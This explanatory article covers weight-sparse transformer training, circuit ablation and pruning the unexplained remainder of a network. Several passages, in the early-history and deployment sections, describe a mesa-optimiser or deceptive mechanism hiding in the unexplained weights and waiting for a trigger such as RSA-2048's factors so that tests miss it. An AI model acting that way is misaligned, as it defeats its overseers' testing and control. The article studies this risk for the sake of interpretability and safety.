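# Training neural networks for interpretability and testing whether the unexplained remainder can be pruned

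## What it means to explain a network and prune the rest

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure gradually adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well, but the people who ran the training usually cannot say how the network arrives at a given output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by taking a trained network apart and describing the algorithm its parts carry out. So far, these descriptions cover only parts of large networks, and the undescribed parts may still do something unwanted.

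One proposal for dealing with the undescribed part of a network is to train the network so that its inner workings are easy to read, explain as much of it as possible, then remove ("prune") the rest and see whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the unexplained part presumably did nothing that mattered. Whether that conclusion holds depends a good deal on what "explain", "remove" and "change" mean, so we define these terms first.

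### Weights, activations and circuits

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit of a network influences another, and it stays the same once training ends. An activation is a unit's value for a particular input. The typical unit, a neuron, multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, whose entries are residual channels. Every layer reads from these channels and adds its result back to them. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately and contain the neurons. Because the residual stream runs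 through the whole model, a neuron in an early layer can affect one many layers later.

The goal of training is to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and at a probability of 0.86 the loss falls to 0.15. A regulariser is a penalty or constraint that developers add to training to favour some kinds of network, such as those in which most weights are exactly zero.

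A circuit is a set of nodes and edges proposed to carry out a given behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide a network into nodes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) divided it as finely as they could. Each node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel, and each edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. For example, a single neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to one residual channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

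The remainder is everything in the network that the explanation leaves out and the test removes. Its size depends on what the explanation is meant to cover. Gao and colleagues look for the circuit behind one narrow task at a time, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code, so the remainder includes the parts of the model used for every other task. The more ambitious three-step proposal keeps all the circuits that anyone has explained, across all tasks, and removes only what nobody understands. Success on the narrow test is some evidence that the broader one could succeed, but it is far from showing that it would.

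Pruning is harder when a network has superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. This is one hypothesis for why single neurons in ordinary trained networks seldom match single concepts. For example, two neurons can represent three features as the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the second neuron preserves the first feature but turns both of the others into −0.5, so later layers can't distinguish them. If a researcher had explained only one of those two features, they couldn't assign the second neuron to either the circuit or the remainder. Pruning node by node therefore makes sense only where superposition is mild, which is a large part of the reason for changing how the network trains.

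### Ablation in a network of four nodes

To ablate a node is to replace its activation in order to remove its influence. (Researchers also ablate parts of weight matrices.) The replacement can come from three places:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation freezes it at its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation gives it the value it had on some other input.

A very small network can show what these do. Let X and T be input nodes, H a middle node and Y the output. X feeds H with weight 2, H feeds Y with weight 1, and T feeds Y directly with weight −10. Without the nonlinear function, Y = 2X − 10T. Suppose X takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and T is 0 on 99% of inputs and 1 on the other 1%, whatever the value of X. A researcher who has only seen the network run on inputs where T is 0 gives the explanation that it doubles X. Her circuit consists of X, H, Y and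 the two edges connecting them, which leaves T and its edge to Y as the remainder.

| | X = 3, T = 0 | X = 5, T = 0 | X = 3, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Zero ablation of T | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean ablation of T | 5.9 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Resample ablation of T, from an ordinary input | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Zero ablation of H | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Mean ablation of H | 6 | 6 | −4 |

The choice of ablation matters even here. Mean ablation of T shifts the output by 0.1 on every ordinary input, although T does nothing on those inputs. Mean ablation of H gives the wrong answer when X is 5 and the right answer when X is 3, but only because 3 is the average value of X.

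A careful researcher runs two tests on a circuit. Ablating everything outside it tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on their circuits and report that the task loss stayed about the same in the first and got much worse in the second. The doubling circuit also passes both tests if every test input is ordinary, even though the network still contains T, with its weight of −10.

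### The argument and its premises

Written out as an argument, the proposal has four premises.

1. Training can favour networks whose circuits people can read.
2. People, or tools they trust, can then explain most of such a network.
3. They can remove the remainder and leave the explained parts in working order.
4. If behaviour does not change materially after the removal, the remainder was unimportant.

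The training step tests premise 1. A researcher trains one network with a regulariser and another without, brings both to the same loss, and compares their circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* notes that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others. If each had only a few dozen connections, there should be much less to trace. Readability is harder to measure than circuit size, which Gao and colleagues call only a proxy for interpretability. A regulariser also achieves little if it makes a network readable by making it much less capable.

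Premise 2 depends on how "most" is measured. In the toy network, the explained circuit contains two of the three edges (67 per cent), and on its own it gives the right output on 99 per cent of all inputs and 100 per cent of ordinary ones. The most useful measure for the proposal is the explained share, meaning the part of a network's performance that survives when a researcher keeps only the explained parts. It needs a stated measure of performance and a stated set of inputs. A high explained share does not guarantee high faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation describes the computation that the original network performs, because two different mechanisms can give the same outputs.

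The pruning step tests premise 3. Pruning requires the explained and unexplained parts of the network to be separable, and superposition may mean that they are not. A pruned network can also still perform its task but by a different mechanism. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) raises this concern about the circuits that Gao and colleagues extracted.

Testing premise 4 requires deciding how large a change counts as material, preferably before looking at the results. Researchers then look for a case in which the remainder does matter by removing different combinations of its parts and testing on many kinds of input. Experiments can confirm the first three premises for a particular network, but no finite set of tests can fully establish premise 4, because it infers what the remainder is capable of doing from what the network did in the tests.

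### Deploying the pruned network, or the whole one

How much this gap matters depends on which network developers deploy. If they deploy the pruned one, the remainder can no longer affect the output, whatever it contained. In the toy network, once T is gone, nothing can pull the output down to −4. Premise 4 then matters little, because nobody is relying on the remainder being harmless.

Other questions replace it. One is how much capability was removed with the remainder, including abilities the developers forgot to test. Another is whether they understand what they kept, since a wrong explanation of a retained circuit is as dangerous after pruning as before. Developers who find that the pruned network performs worse will also want to train it a little more, but further training changes the weights they have explained, so they would have to check the explanation again.

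Alternatively, developers might prune a copy, observe that its behaviour is unchanged, and deploy the whole network. They have an obvious motive to do so if the whole network performs slightly better. Pruning is then only evidence about the deployed network, which still contains the unexplained remainder, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4.

To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting an input that turns up once in N cases, a tester needs about 3N random inputs. That means 300 for the toy network and three million for a trigger that turns up once in a million cases. If the trigger never occurs in the test data, no number of test inputs is enough. The safety researcher Daniel Filan gave an example of such a trigger in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). A system in training will never see the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factored,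 but they may become known one day. A mesa-optimiser, a part of a trained network that pursues a goal of its own, could wait for those factors before acting, so ablating it would not change the network's output on test inputs.

This case is deliberately extreme, but it shows how the two uses of pruning differ, whether or not it is likely. If such a part lies in the remainder, pruning the deployed network removes it without anyone having to find it, whereas pruning used as evidence does not detect it.

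### Early versions of the idea

The proposal developed largely on internet forums where AI safety researchers discuss unfinished work. Filan set out the underlying aim in a June 2018 post, which his research centre, CHAI, announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode for the algorithm inside it. By 2020 he had added the training step, in which developers would ideally regularise models for transparency with little or no loss in performance. He thought this plausible because networks often do well under constraints, and because many different networks perform about equally well on a task, so some of them might be readable. He also didn't want any machine learning system to do the interpreting unless people had already made that system transparent and verified it, which is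 a strict reading of "tools they trust" in premise 2.

A commenter on *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* argued that the existence of many good networks does not show that a readable one is among them, just as the number of professional basketball players does not show that short ones are easy to find. Filan had cited work that regularises networks so that small decision trees can approximate them. On the hardest task in that work, picking out certain speech sounds, the network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. The commenter also estimated that human labour already made up more than 99 per cent of the cost of understanding an image classifier. Even if that labour grew only in proportion to the size of the network, an understood system would cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one. Filan agreed that the goal was difficult but replied that nobody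 knew how difficult, because so few people had tried. The estimate assumes that people interpret the network by hand, so it counts most against the strictest form of premise 2.

Discussion of the remainder began in the same year, in replies to Evan Hubinger's forum post *Zoom In*. The post introduced an article in which Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI argued that circuits can be studied rigorously, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. One commenter feared that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95 per cent of a network's weights while missing something important, such as deception, in the other 5 per cent. Another suggested rewriting the understood algorithms as a separate program and measuring how much performance fell without the 5 per cent. Too large a fall would count against the claim to have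 understood the network. A third reply contained the whole proposal: once researchers know what causes readable circuits, they could regularise for them, raise the 95 per cent to 99.9, and believe that "pruning the rest isn't a big deal".

The same thread contains the main disagreement about premise 4. One participant held that a really dangerous mechanism would be unlikely to end up in the unexplained 5 per cent by chance, and that something working against the researchers would have to hide it there. Another doubted this because training may produce computations that are hard to unravel even without an adversary. If the first view is right, the unexplained part of a network without such an adversary is mostly clutter, and a test on ordinary inputs is fairly good evidence. If the second is right, researchers can infer little about what the remainder contains from its size.

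*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (2022), a small experiment by Udell, Park and NickyP, started from the idea that networks which perform a task equally well might share a common core, or skeleton, which pruning would expose. They trained networks with a regulariser and deleted the very small weights. The networks shrank a great deal without an unacceptable change in loss or accuracy. But when they compared the pruned networks by their loss on a task outside the training distribution, the networks did not clearly converge on one skeleton. The result is preliminary and concerns a shared core, not a hidden danger. Still, loss and accuracy on the original task alone would not have revealed the difference.

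## Training a language model with few nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues favoured readable circuits in the most direct way, by allowing a network very few connections. They call a model weight-sparse if most of its weights are exactly zero, and dense if almost none are. L0 is the number of nonzero weights. A low L0 leaves fewer edges to trace. It should also reduce superposition, because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few residual channels can do little to spread one concept over many of them.

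Their models are small transformers in the style of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and read at most 256 tokens at a time. The training data is Python code that two versions of GPT-4 generated: 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full variety of Python. Gao and colleagues included the simple code hoping to see clean circuits in small models, but they did not test how much it helped, so it may partly explain why the circuits are clean.

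### The training procedure

At each training step, a program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, and an optimiser uses it to update the weights. Gao and colleagues use AdamW, a standard optimiser that bases each update on running averages of past gradients. After each update, they keep the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix and set the others to exactly zero, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero entries.

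Suppose a matrix has four weights, (0.50, −0.03, 0, 0), and only two may be nonzero after each update. An update changes them to (0.49, −0.02, 0.04, 0.01). The two largest in absolute value are now 0.49 and 0.04, so the second weight is set to zero and the third stays nonzero. This can happen because the optimiser still calculates gradients and averages for the zero weights. But a zero weight starts from zero at every step, so it can become nonzero only if a single update makes it one of the two largest in absolute value.

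A weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance, but keeping the largest weights gave Gao and colleagues a slightly lower loss at every level of sparsity than a smooth approximation of L0 that Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2018. Keeping a set number of weights also fixes L0 exactly, so Gao and colleagues can widen a model without changing how many nonzero weights it has.

Much of the remaining recipe deals with problems that this rule creates, such as when to start removing weights. Gao and colleagues begin with a fully dense model and lower L0 linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for their largest and sparsest models. They find that this helps the optimiser, presumably because training can explore many connections before only a few remain. The timetable may not matter much. Because of a bug, the biases and the matrices that convert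 tokens to activations and back went from dense to sparse within a fairly small number of steps in the middle of training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so Gao and colleagues left it in.

Gao and colleagues also had to change the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Sparser models train best with larger updates, so they multiply the usual learning rate by one over the square root of L0. If L0 falls to a thousandth of its starting value, this factor grows about 32 times. Without it, they got no benefit from lowering L0 gradually. Because large updates can make training unstable, they take two standard precautions. They raise the learning rate from a low value over the first 1 per cent of training, and they use gradient clipping, which they call essential, to scale down any gradient whose root mean square exceeds 1.

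Heavy cutting can also leave a neuron with so few connections that it stops contributing anything, becoming a "dead neuron". To reduce this, the procedure keeps at least four nonzero weights in each neuron and attention channel. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use this rule again, because it raises the loss, its effect on interpretability is unclear, and it may keep useless neurons alive, which would make a random sample of the model look less readable than it should.

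The model differs from GPT-2 in a few ways. At every node location, it keeps the quarter of activations furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity gave better results than weight sparsity alone, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size. The attention heads have only 16 channels each, because Gao and colleagues had the impression that small heads were more likely to have a single meaning. They also chose a form of normalisation (the rescaling of activations between layers) that keeps zeros at zero, so that a zero in the residual stream always means the same thing.

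Finally, the model includes a dense bigram table, which has an entry for every pair of tokens. The entries for the current token are added directly to the model's scores for the next one. In Python, for example, a colon at the end of a line usually comes before a new line. Without the table, a sparse model would have to use its limited nonzero weights to memorise thousands of such facts. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, several times the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the models with the lowest L0. The table lowers the loss and makes the model only slightly harder to interpret, because anyone can look up what an entry does.

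### Twenty tasks and a sixteenfold difference

To test whether this makes circuits easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks. Each gives the model the beginning of some Python code and two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it must work out from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing. For each task, they used an algorithm that learns which nodes to keep to search for the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15. They mean-ablated every other node, replacing its activation with its average over the pretraining data. Their main measure of interpretability was the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks.

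In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and this held at every task loss tested. Matching the pretraining loss is important because a model that had learned less might well have smaller circuits.

Part of the difference in circuit size comes from counting edges. In a dense model nearly every possible edge exists, so ten neurons reading from ten residual channels have a hundred edges between them. In a sparse model the same twenty nodes might have a dozen, so the circuit would look smaller even if both models used the same number of nodes. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the February 2026 replication, measures circuits in nodes. It found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of its three natural-language tasks, and on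 the third only some sparse models had an advantage, although it disputes that such circuits show what the model really does. Counting edges therefore does not explain the whole difference, but the factor of 16 applies to edges, on simple Python tasks.

### How the model closes a string

The quotation-mark task has the clearest circuit. Its inputs differ only in the token that opens the string, which is either `('` or `("`. Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

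It helps to know how an attention head works. For the current token the head calculates a query, and for each token it can look at, a key and a value. It multiplies the query by each key and converts the products into positive weights that add up to 1, an operation called softmax. Its output is the average of the values under those weights. The circuit uses one such head, in four steps:

1. The opening token writes to one residual channel if it contains a single quote and to another if it contains a double quote.
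2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels and write to two more. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.
3. When the string is about to end, a head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote and ignores the tokens in between.
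4. The head writes the type to a fifth channel, which raises the probability of the matching quotation mark.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the product of query and key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at each of twenty other tokens. Softmax makes each attention weight proportional to e raised to the product, so the opening quote receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or about 0.993. If the value is +1 at a double opening quote, −1 at a single one, and 0 at every other token, the head outputs 0.993 for a double quote and −0.993 for a single one. The string's length hardly affects the output unless the string is very long.

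Gao and colleagues checked some of this on ordinary code as well as on the task. They describe the query as constant, so they tested this by fixing it at a constant value across the pretraining distribution, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant leaves about 18% of the query's effect on the loss unexplained. The fifth channel also keeps its meaning outside the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this channel because it was so clear, and other nodes in the circuit have more than one use.

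The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take the low total of 41 as a sign that a researcher could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The other 32 edges are still a difficulty for anyone who wants to prune whatever is unexplained, because the explanation keeps the neurons and channels they belong to but does not mention the edges themselves.

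### Counting brackets, and the errors it predicts

In a second task, the model must decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. A flat list such as `[5, 3` needs one, and a nested list such as `[[5, 3` needs two. The circuit for this task is more complicated, but its main idea is simple.

Each opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up into a detector for opening brackets. The head that uses this detector has a query near zero, so it gives every token about the same weight and averages the detector's values over the context. It writes the average to channel 1249, where a larger number means deeper nesting. A head in layer 4 then turns this number into a yes-or-no output using an attention sink, a learned constant that takes attention weight away from the real tokens. The sink takes almost all the weight when the nesting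 number is small, so the head outputs almost nothing. Once the number is large enough, the tokens outweigh the sink and the head makes the double bracket a more likely prediction.

An average is an odd way to count, because it depends on how many other tokens there are. With an invented threshold of 0.15, it would behave like this:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Ending chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
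| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error and then found both in the unpruned model. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When they made nested lists longer, up to about 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 shrank and the model eventually gave a single closing bracket a higher probability than a double one.

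This is better evidence for the explanation than a low task loss, because a circuit that only happened to give the right answers would be no reason to expect these particular mistakes. But long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, which Gao and colleagues take to mean that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. If many models share the weakness, finding it in this one is less specific evidence for the details of this circuit. The match between the errors and the activation of one channel is harder to attribute to a shared weakness.

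The diagram of seven nodes and four edges also omits many components and connections. The six channels that the explanation relies on have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues leave another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of the description, and these have 1,217 more. They removed some components by hand because they seemed redundant, and rescaled two activations to compensate. One of these components, a later attention layer, appeared only to amplify the nesting signal. Replacing its contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. This supports the view that the layer is mostly redundant. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition when used freely, and they think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

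Their third example is a partial explanation. The model has to use the type of a variable called `current`, which is either a set or a string. An attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again later, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. The channels involved have 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues understand the route the information takes but do not claim to have explained every activation along it.

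### How many of the weights anyone can explain

Each of these three circuits took a researcher about a day of work, and Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. Sampling weights at random gives a better idea of how large these parts are. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) did this for the MLP layers of a model that Gao and colleagues released.

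They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then looks at the affected passages and writes short Python functions that try to pick them out. One such function, for instance, checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. To test a function, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove the weight everywhere except where the function returns true, and calculate

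recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and keeping it only at the chosen tokens gives 2.3401, that recovers 75 per cent of the damage. The reverse test keeps the weight everywhere except at the chosen tokens. A function passes if the first test recovers at least 75 per cent of the damage and the second recovers at most 25 per cent. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a function that is always true would recover all the damage without explaining anything about the weight.

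About 35 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights passed on a fresh sample of text, and 15 per cent passed reliably over ten such samples. Of two models trained on the same simple stories, the sparse one had a reliable pass rate of 9.6 per cent and the dense one 1.5 per cent. The rate for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, was 0.4 per cent. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but left the four models in the same order, so the comparison between sparse and dense models is much more robust than any single percentage.

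These figures may be too low, because the functions use only nearby tokens and can't express a condition such as "inside an open string". They also overstate how much is understood, since predicting when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of the parameters in sparse models have explanations if zero weights count as trivially explained. This is a poor measure of progress, because a model with 99 per cent zero weights would score 99 per cent before anybody had explained anything. Most of the weights that do something still have no reliable description, even of when they matter.

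### Capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights (L0) and about ten million to a billion total weights, including zeros. When they lowered L0 at a fixed total size, the circuits shrank but the pretraining loss rose. Changing L0 alone therefore only lets developers choose how much capability to give up for readability.

When Gao and colleagues widened the model by adding residual channels but kept the number of nonzero weights (L0) the same, the loss fell and the circuits got smaller. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of possible connections, so the same number of nonzero weights can form many more patterns, including every pattern available to the narrower model. The weights are also spread over twice as many neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections on average, and a concept that had to share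 a neuron in the narrower model can have its own.

Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. A team that wants readable circuits therefore can't simply train until the loss stops improving, as it might with an ordinary model.

Sparsity also doesn't improve every measure of readability. A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off than if its exact strength matters, as it does for the nesting number. Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measuring the task loss. Wider models with the same L0 did better under this constraint, in line with the results on circuit size. But at a fixed total size, models with a higher L0 also did better, the opposite of the trend for circuit size. The results were noisy, but they suggest that cutting connections may sometimes push information into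 the strengths of the remaining activations, which an edge count doesn't measure.

### Why the method is expensive

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability, because its nonzero weights are scattered about the matrix. The fast part of a modern AI chip multiplies whole blocks of adjacent numbers, and Gao and colleagues put its speed on Nvidia's H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second. The chip's other circuits can pick out individual weights but manage about 60 trillion. A program must therefore either multiply blocks made up almost entirely of zeros or use the slower circuits, which finish sooner when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero.

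Training is also inefficient because any zero weight might become nonzero at the next step, so the program must compute gradients for all of them. For a matrix of a million weights, of which a thousand are nonzero, it computes a million gradients, and AdamW stores two running averages for every weight. Dead neurons and the dense first phase of training add to the inefficiency.

Better software would help with some of this, and the code from the February 2026 replication already trains about three times faster in its developer's tests. Gao and colleagues also propose estimating which weights will survive instead of checking all of them at every step. But they think even purpose-built hardware could not close the gap, because a chip needs extra space to route every weight separately. They expect nobody to train a frontier model this way. According to the forum post announcing the work, they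 eventually aim to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. They hope it would help build a general theory of how such models work.

Even that is a long way off, and cost isn't the only obstacle. Gao and colleagues report that it is difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable. The abstract of their 2026 ICML paper still mentions this limit, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Harder behaviours also need larger circuits. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the forum post that a model's high-level goals presumably involve a lot more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that explanations at the level of single neurons would become enormous for complex behaviour, and that people may need automated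 tools to understand them. They also allow that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### Cheaper routes from a model that already exists

Much of the compute goes into training a sparse model from scratch. Two later projects instead start with an ordinary pretrained model and then make part of its structure sparse.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduce the number of connections between tokens and leave the weights dense. They put a gate on each link from one token to another and train the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss below a set limit. Training pushes harder to close gates when the loss is under the limit and eases off when it is over. GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its attention links with a limit that allowed its loss to rise by 0.02 nats, and OLMo-7B,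 which has 7 billion parameters, used 0.44 per cent with an allowed rise of 0.04 nats. Circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges, though here an edge joins whole attention heads and MLP layers. The method scales far better than weight-sparse training and shows which tokens and components exchange information, but it does not untangle the computation inside each MLP layer.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates a row of new units between A and B, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. Given a fixed limit on nonzero entries, the method chooses A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of text. It alternates between the two matrices, improving one while holding the other fixed.

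They applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, with 26.77 million nonzero entries. Small errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the loss came to 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries a little further, without adding new ones, and the loss fell to 3.44. A model they trained by Gao and colleagues' method, with about the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. Their own procedure used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 2.884 billion used to train that model. That figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but the comparison is still the right one for someone who already has a model and wants to make it more readable.

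Yan and colleagues also looked for circuits for four language tasks in both models. On two tasks the results were similar. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model with sparse pretraining did little or no harm, and sometimes helped, so the circuit was not necessary for the task. The circuits from the factorised GPT-2 were necessary for all four tasks. These results show that sparse pretraining does not always produce circuits that matter, but they are not a very strong test of Gao and colleagues' recipe. About a third of the weights in the comparison model were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The comparison model also had no activation sparsity, and it was trained on less than a tenth as many tokens as Gao and colleagues' dataset contains.

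The largest model Yan and colleagues applied their factorisation to was Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. They replaced only one of its matrices, which avoids the accumulated errors that raised GPT-2's loss to 3.90.

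## Other ways to train for readable circuits, and how networks get round them

Gao and colleagues decide in advance how many weights may be nonzero. Most other methods leave that number open and add a cost to the training objective instead. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, write the objective in a general form:

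total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The developer picks a penalty that is meant to be high for tangled networks and low for readable ones. Training then minimises the task loss plus the penalty multiplied by a number, λ (lambda). Suppose one network has a task loss of 2.00 and a penalty of 50, while another has a task loss of 2.10 and a penalty of 10. At λ = 0.001 the totals are 2.05 and 2.11, so the first network is preferred. At λ = 0.01 they are 2.50 and 2.20, so the second is preferred. λ is therefore the largest rise in task loss that the developer will accept for each unit off the penalty. If λ is too high, training can drive every weight to zero, which minimises a penalty on weights but leaves the network useless.

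Finding a good λ by trial and error means training the network many times. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the attention method above more fully, avoids this by minimising penalty + λ × (task loss − limit). Here λ multiplies the task loss, and the program adjusts it during training to keep the loss near the limit. The developer then only has to justify the limit, which is easier than justifying a value of λ.

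### The size, number and length of connections

The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, shrinks useful weights as well as useless ones. For example, if a weight w has task loss ½(w − 2)², its best value without a penalty is 2. Adding an L1 penalty with coefficient λ = 0.5 moves the minimum to w = 1.5. An L0 penalty instead adds the same 0.5 for any nonzero value. The total is then 0.5 at w = 2 and 2 at w = 0, so the weight stays at 2. If the best value were 0.4, both penalties would set the weight to zero.

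L0 is harder to train with. A small change to a nonzero weight doesn't change the count, so the gradient gives the optimiser no direction, and a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible patterns of zeros to search. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solved this by multiplying each weight by a random gate. Each gate's value starts as a random number between 0 and 1, which is rescaled to a wider range, such as −0.1 to 1.1. Values below 0 are then set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. A gate can therefore be exactly zero, but the probability that it is nonzero changes smoothly as training adjusts the distribution. The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities.

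Louizos and colleagues wanted faster networks that generalise better, not readable ones, but random gates reappear in the attention method.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, penalize each connection for its length as well as its size. They give every neuron a position in a plane (or in three dimensions for images) and penalize the sum of length × |weight| over all connections. If sideways distance isn't counted, this reduces to an L1 penalty. Every 200 training steps, they also swap pairs of neurons in the same layer where doing so shortens the wiring. The neurons' weights move with them, so the output doesn't change, but a swap can get training out of an arrangement that small adjustments would never leave.

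The resulting diagrams are clear. When one output depended on two inputs and a second output on two others, the network split into two modules. Liu and colleagues could also write out, term by term, how their small networks approximated functions such as x² and sin x. On addition modulo 59, the network formed three visible modules, but deleting any one cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, so a module visible in a diagram cannot always be removed without harming performance.

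Liu and colleagues say the method reduces performance modestly or not at all. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, but the loss on one formula rose about tenfold, from a very low 0.00012 to 0.0013. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor in two hours or less, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scales. The two 2025 projects on language models, by Gao and colleagues and by Draye and colleagues, limit the number of connections but not their length.

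Standard attention poses a different problem because softmax gives every token a positive weight. An ordinary penalty can make most of these weights small, but Draye and colleagues point out that small weights still let information through, so they use gates that are either fully open or fully shut. The chance that a gate is open depends on the same query-key product that sets the attention weight, so the pattern of open gates can differ between inputs.

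In a task where GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, 61 attention heads accounted for 90 per cent of the original model's preference for the right answer. In the sparse model nine were enough, and most of the important links ran from each token to one earlier token at a fixed distance. In a prompt for the opposite of "large", five heads carried most of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. These tests used short texts, with GPT-2 trained on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on 512. Draye and colleagues leave open how much the method reduces performance on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

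### An activation function that favours single neurons

Developers can also change the network's design so that tangled representations are harder to form. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this at Anthropic by replacing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by the softmax of all the values in the layer:

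SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

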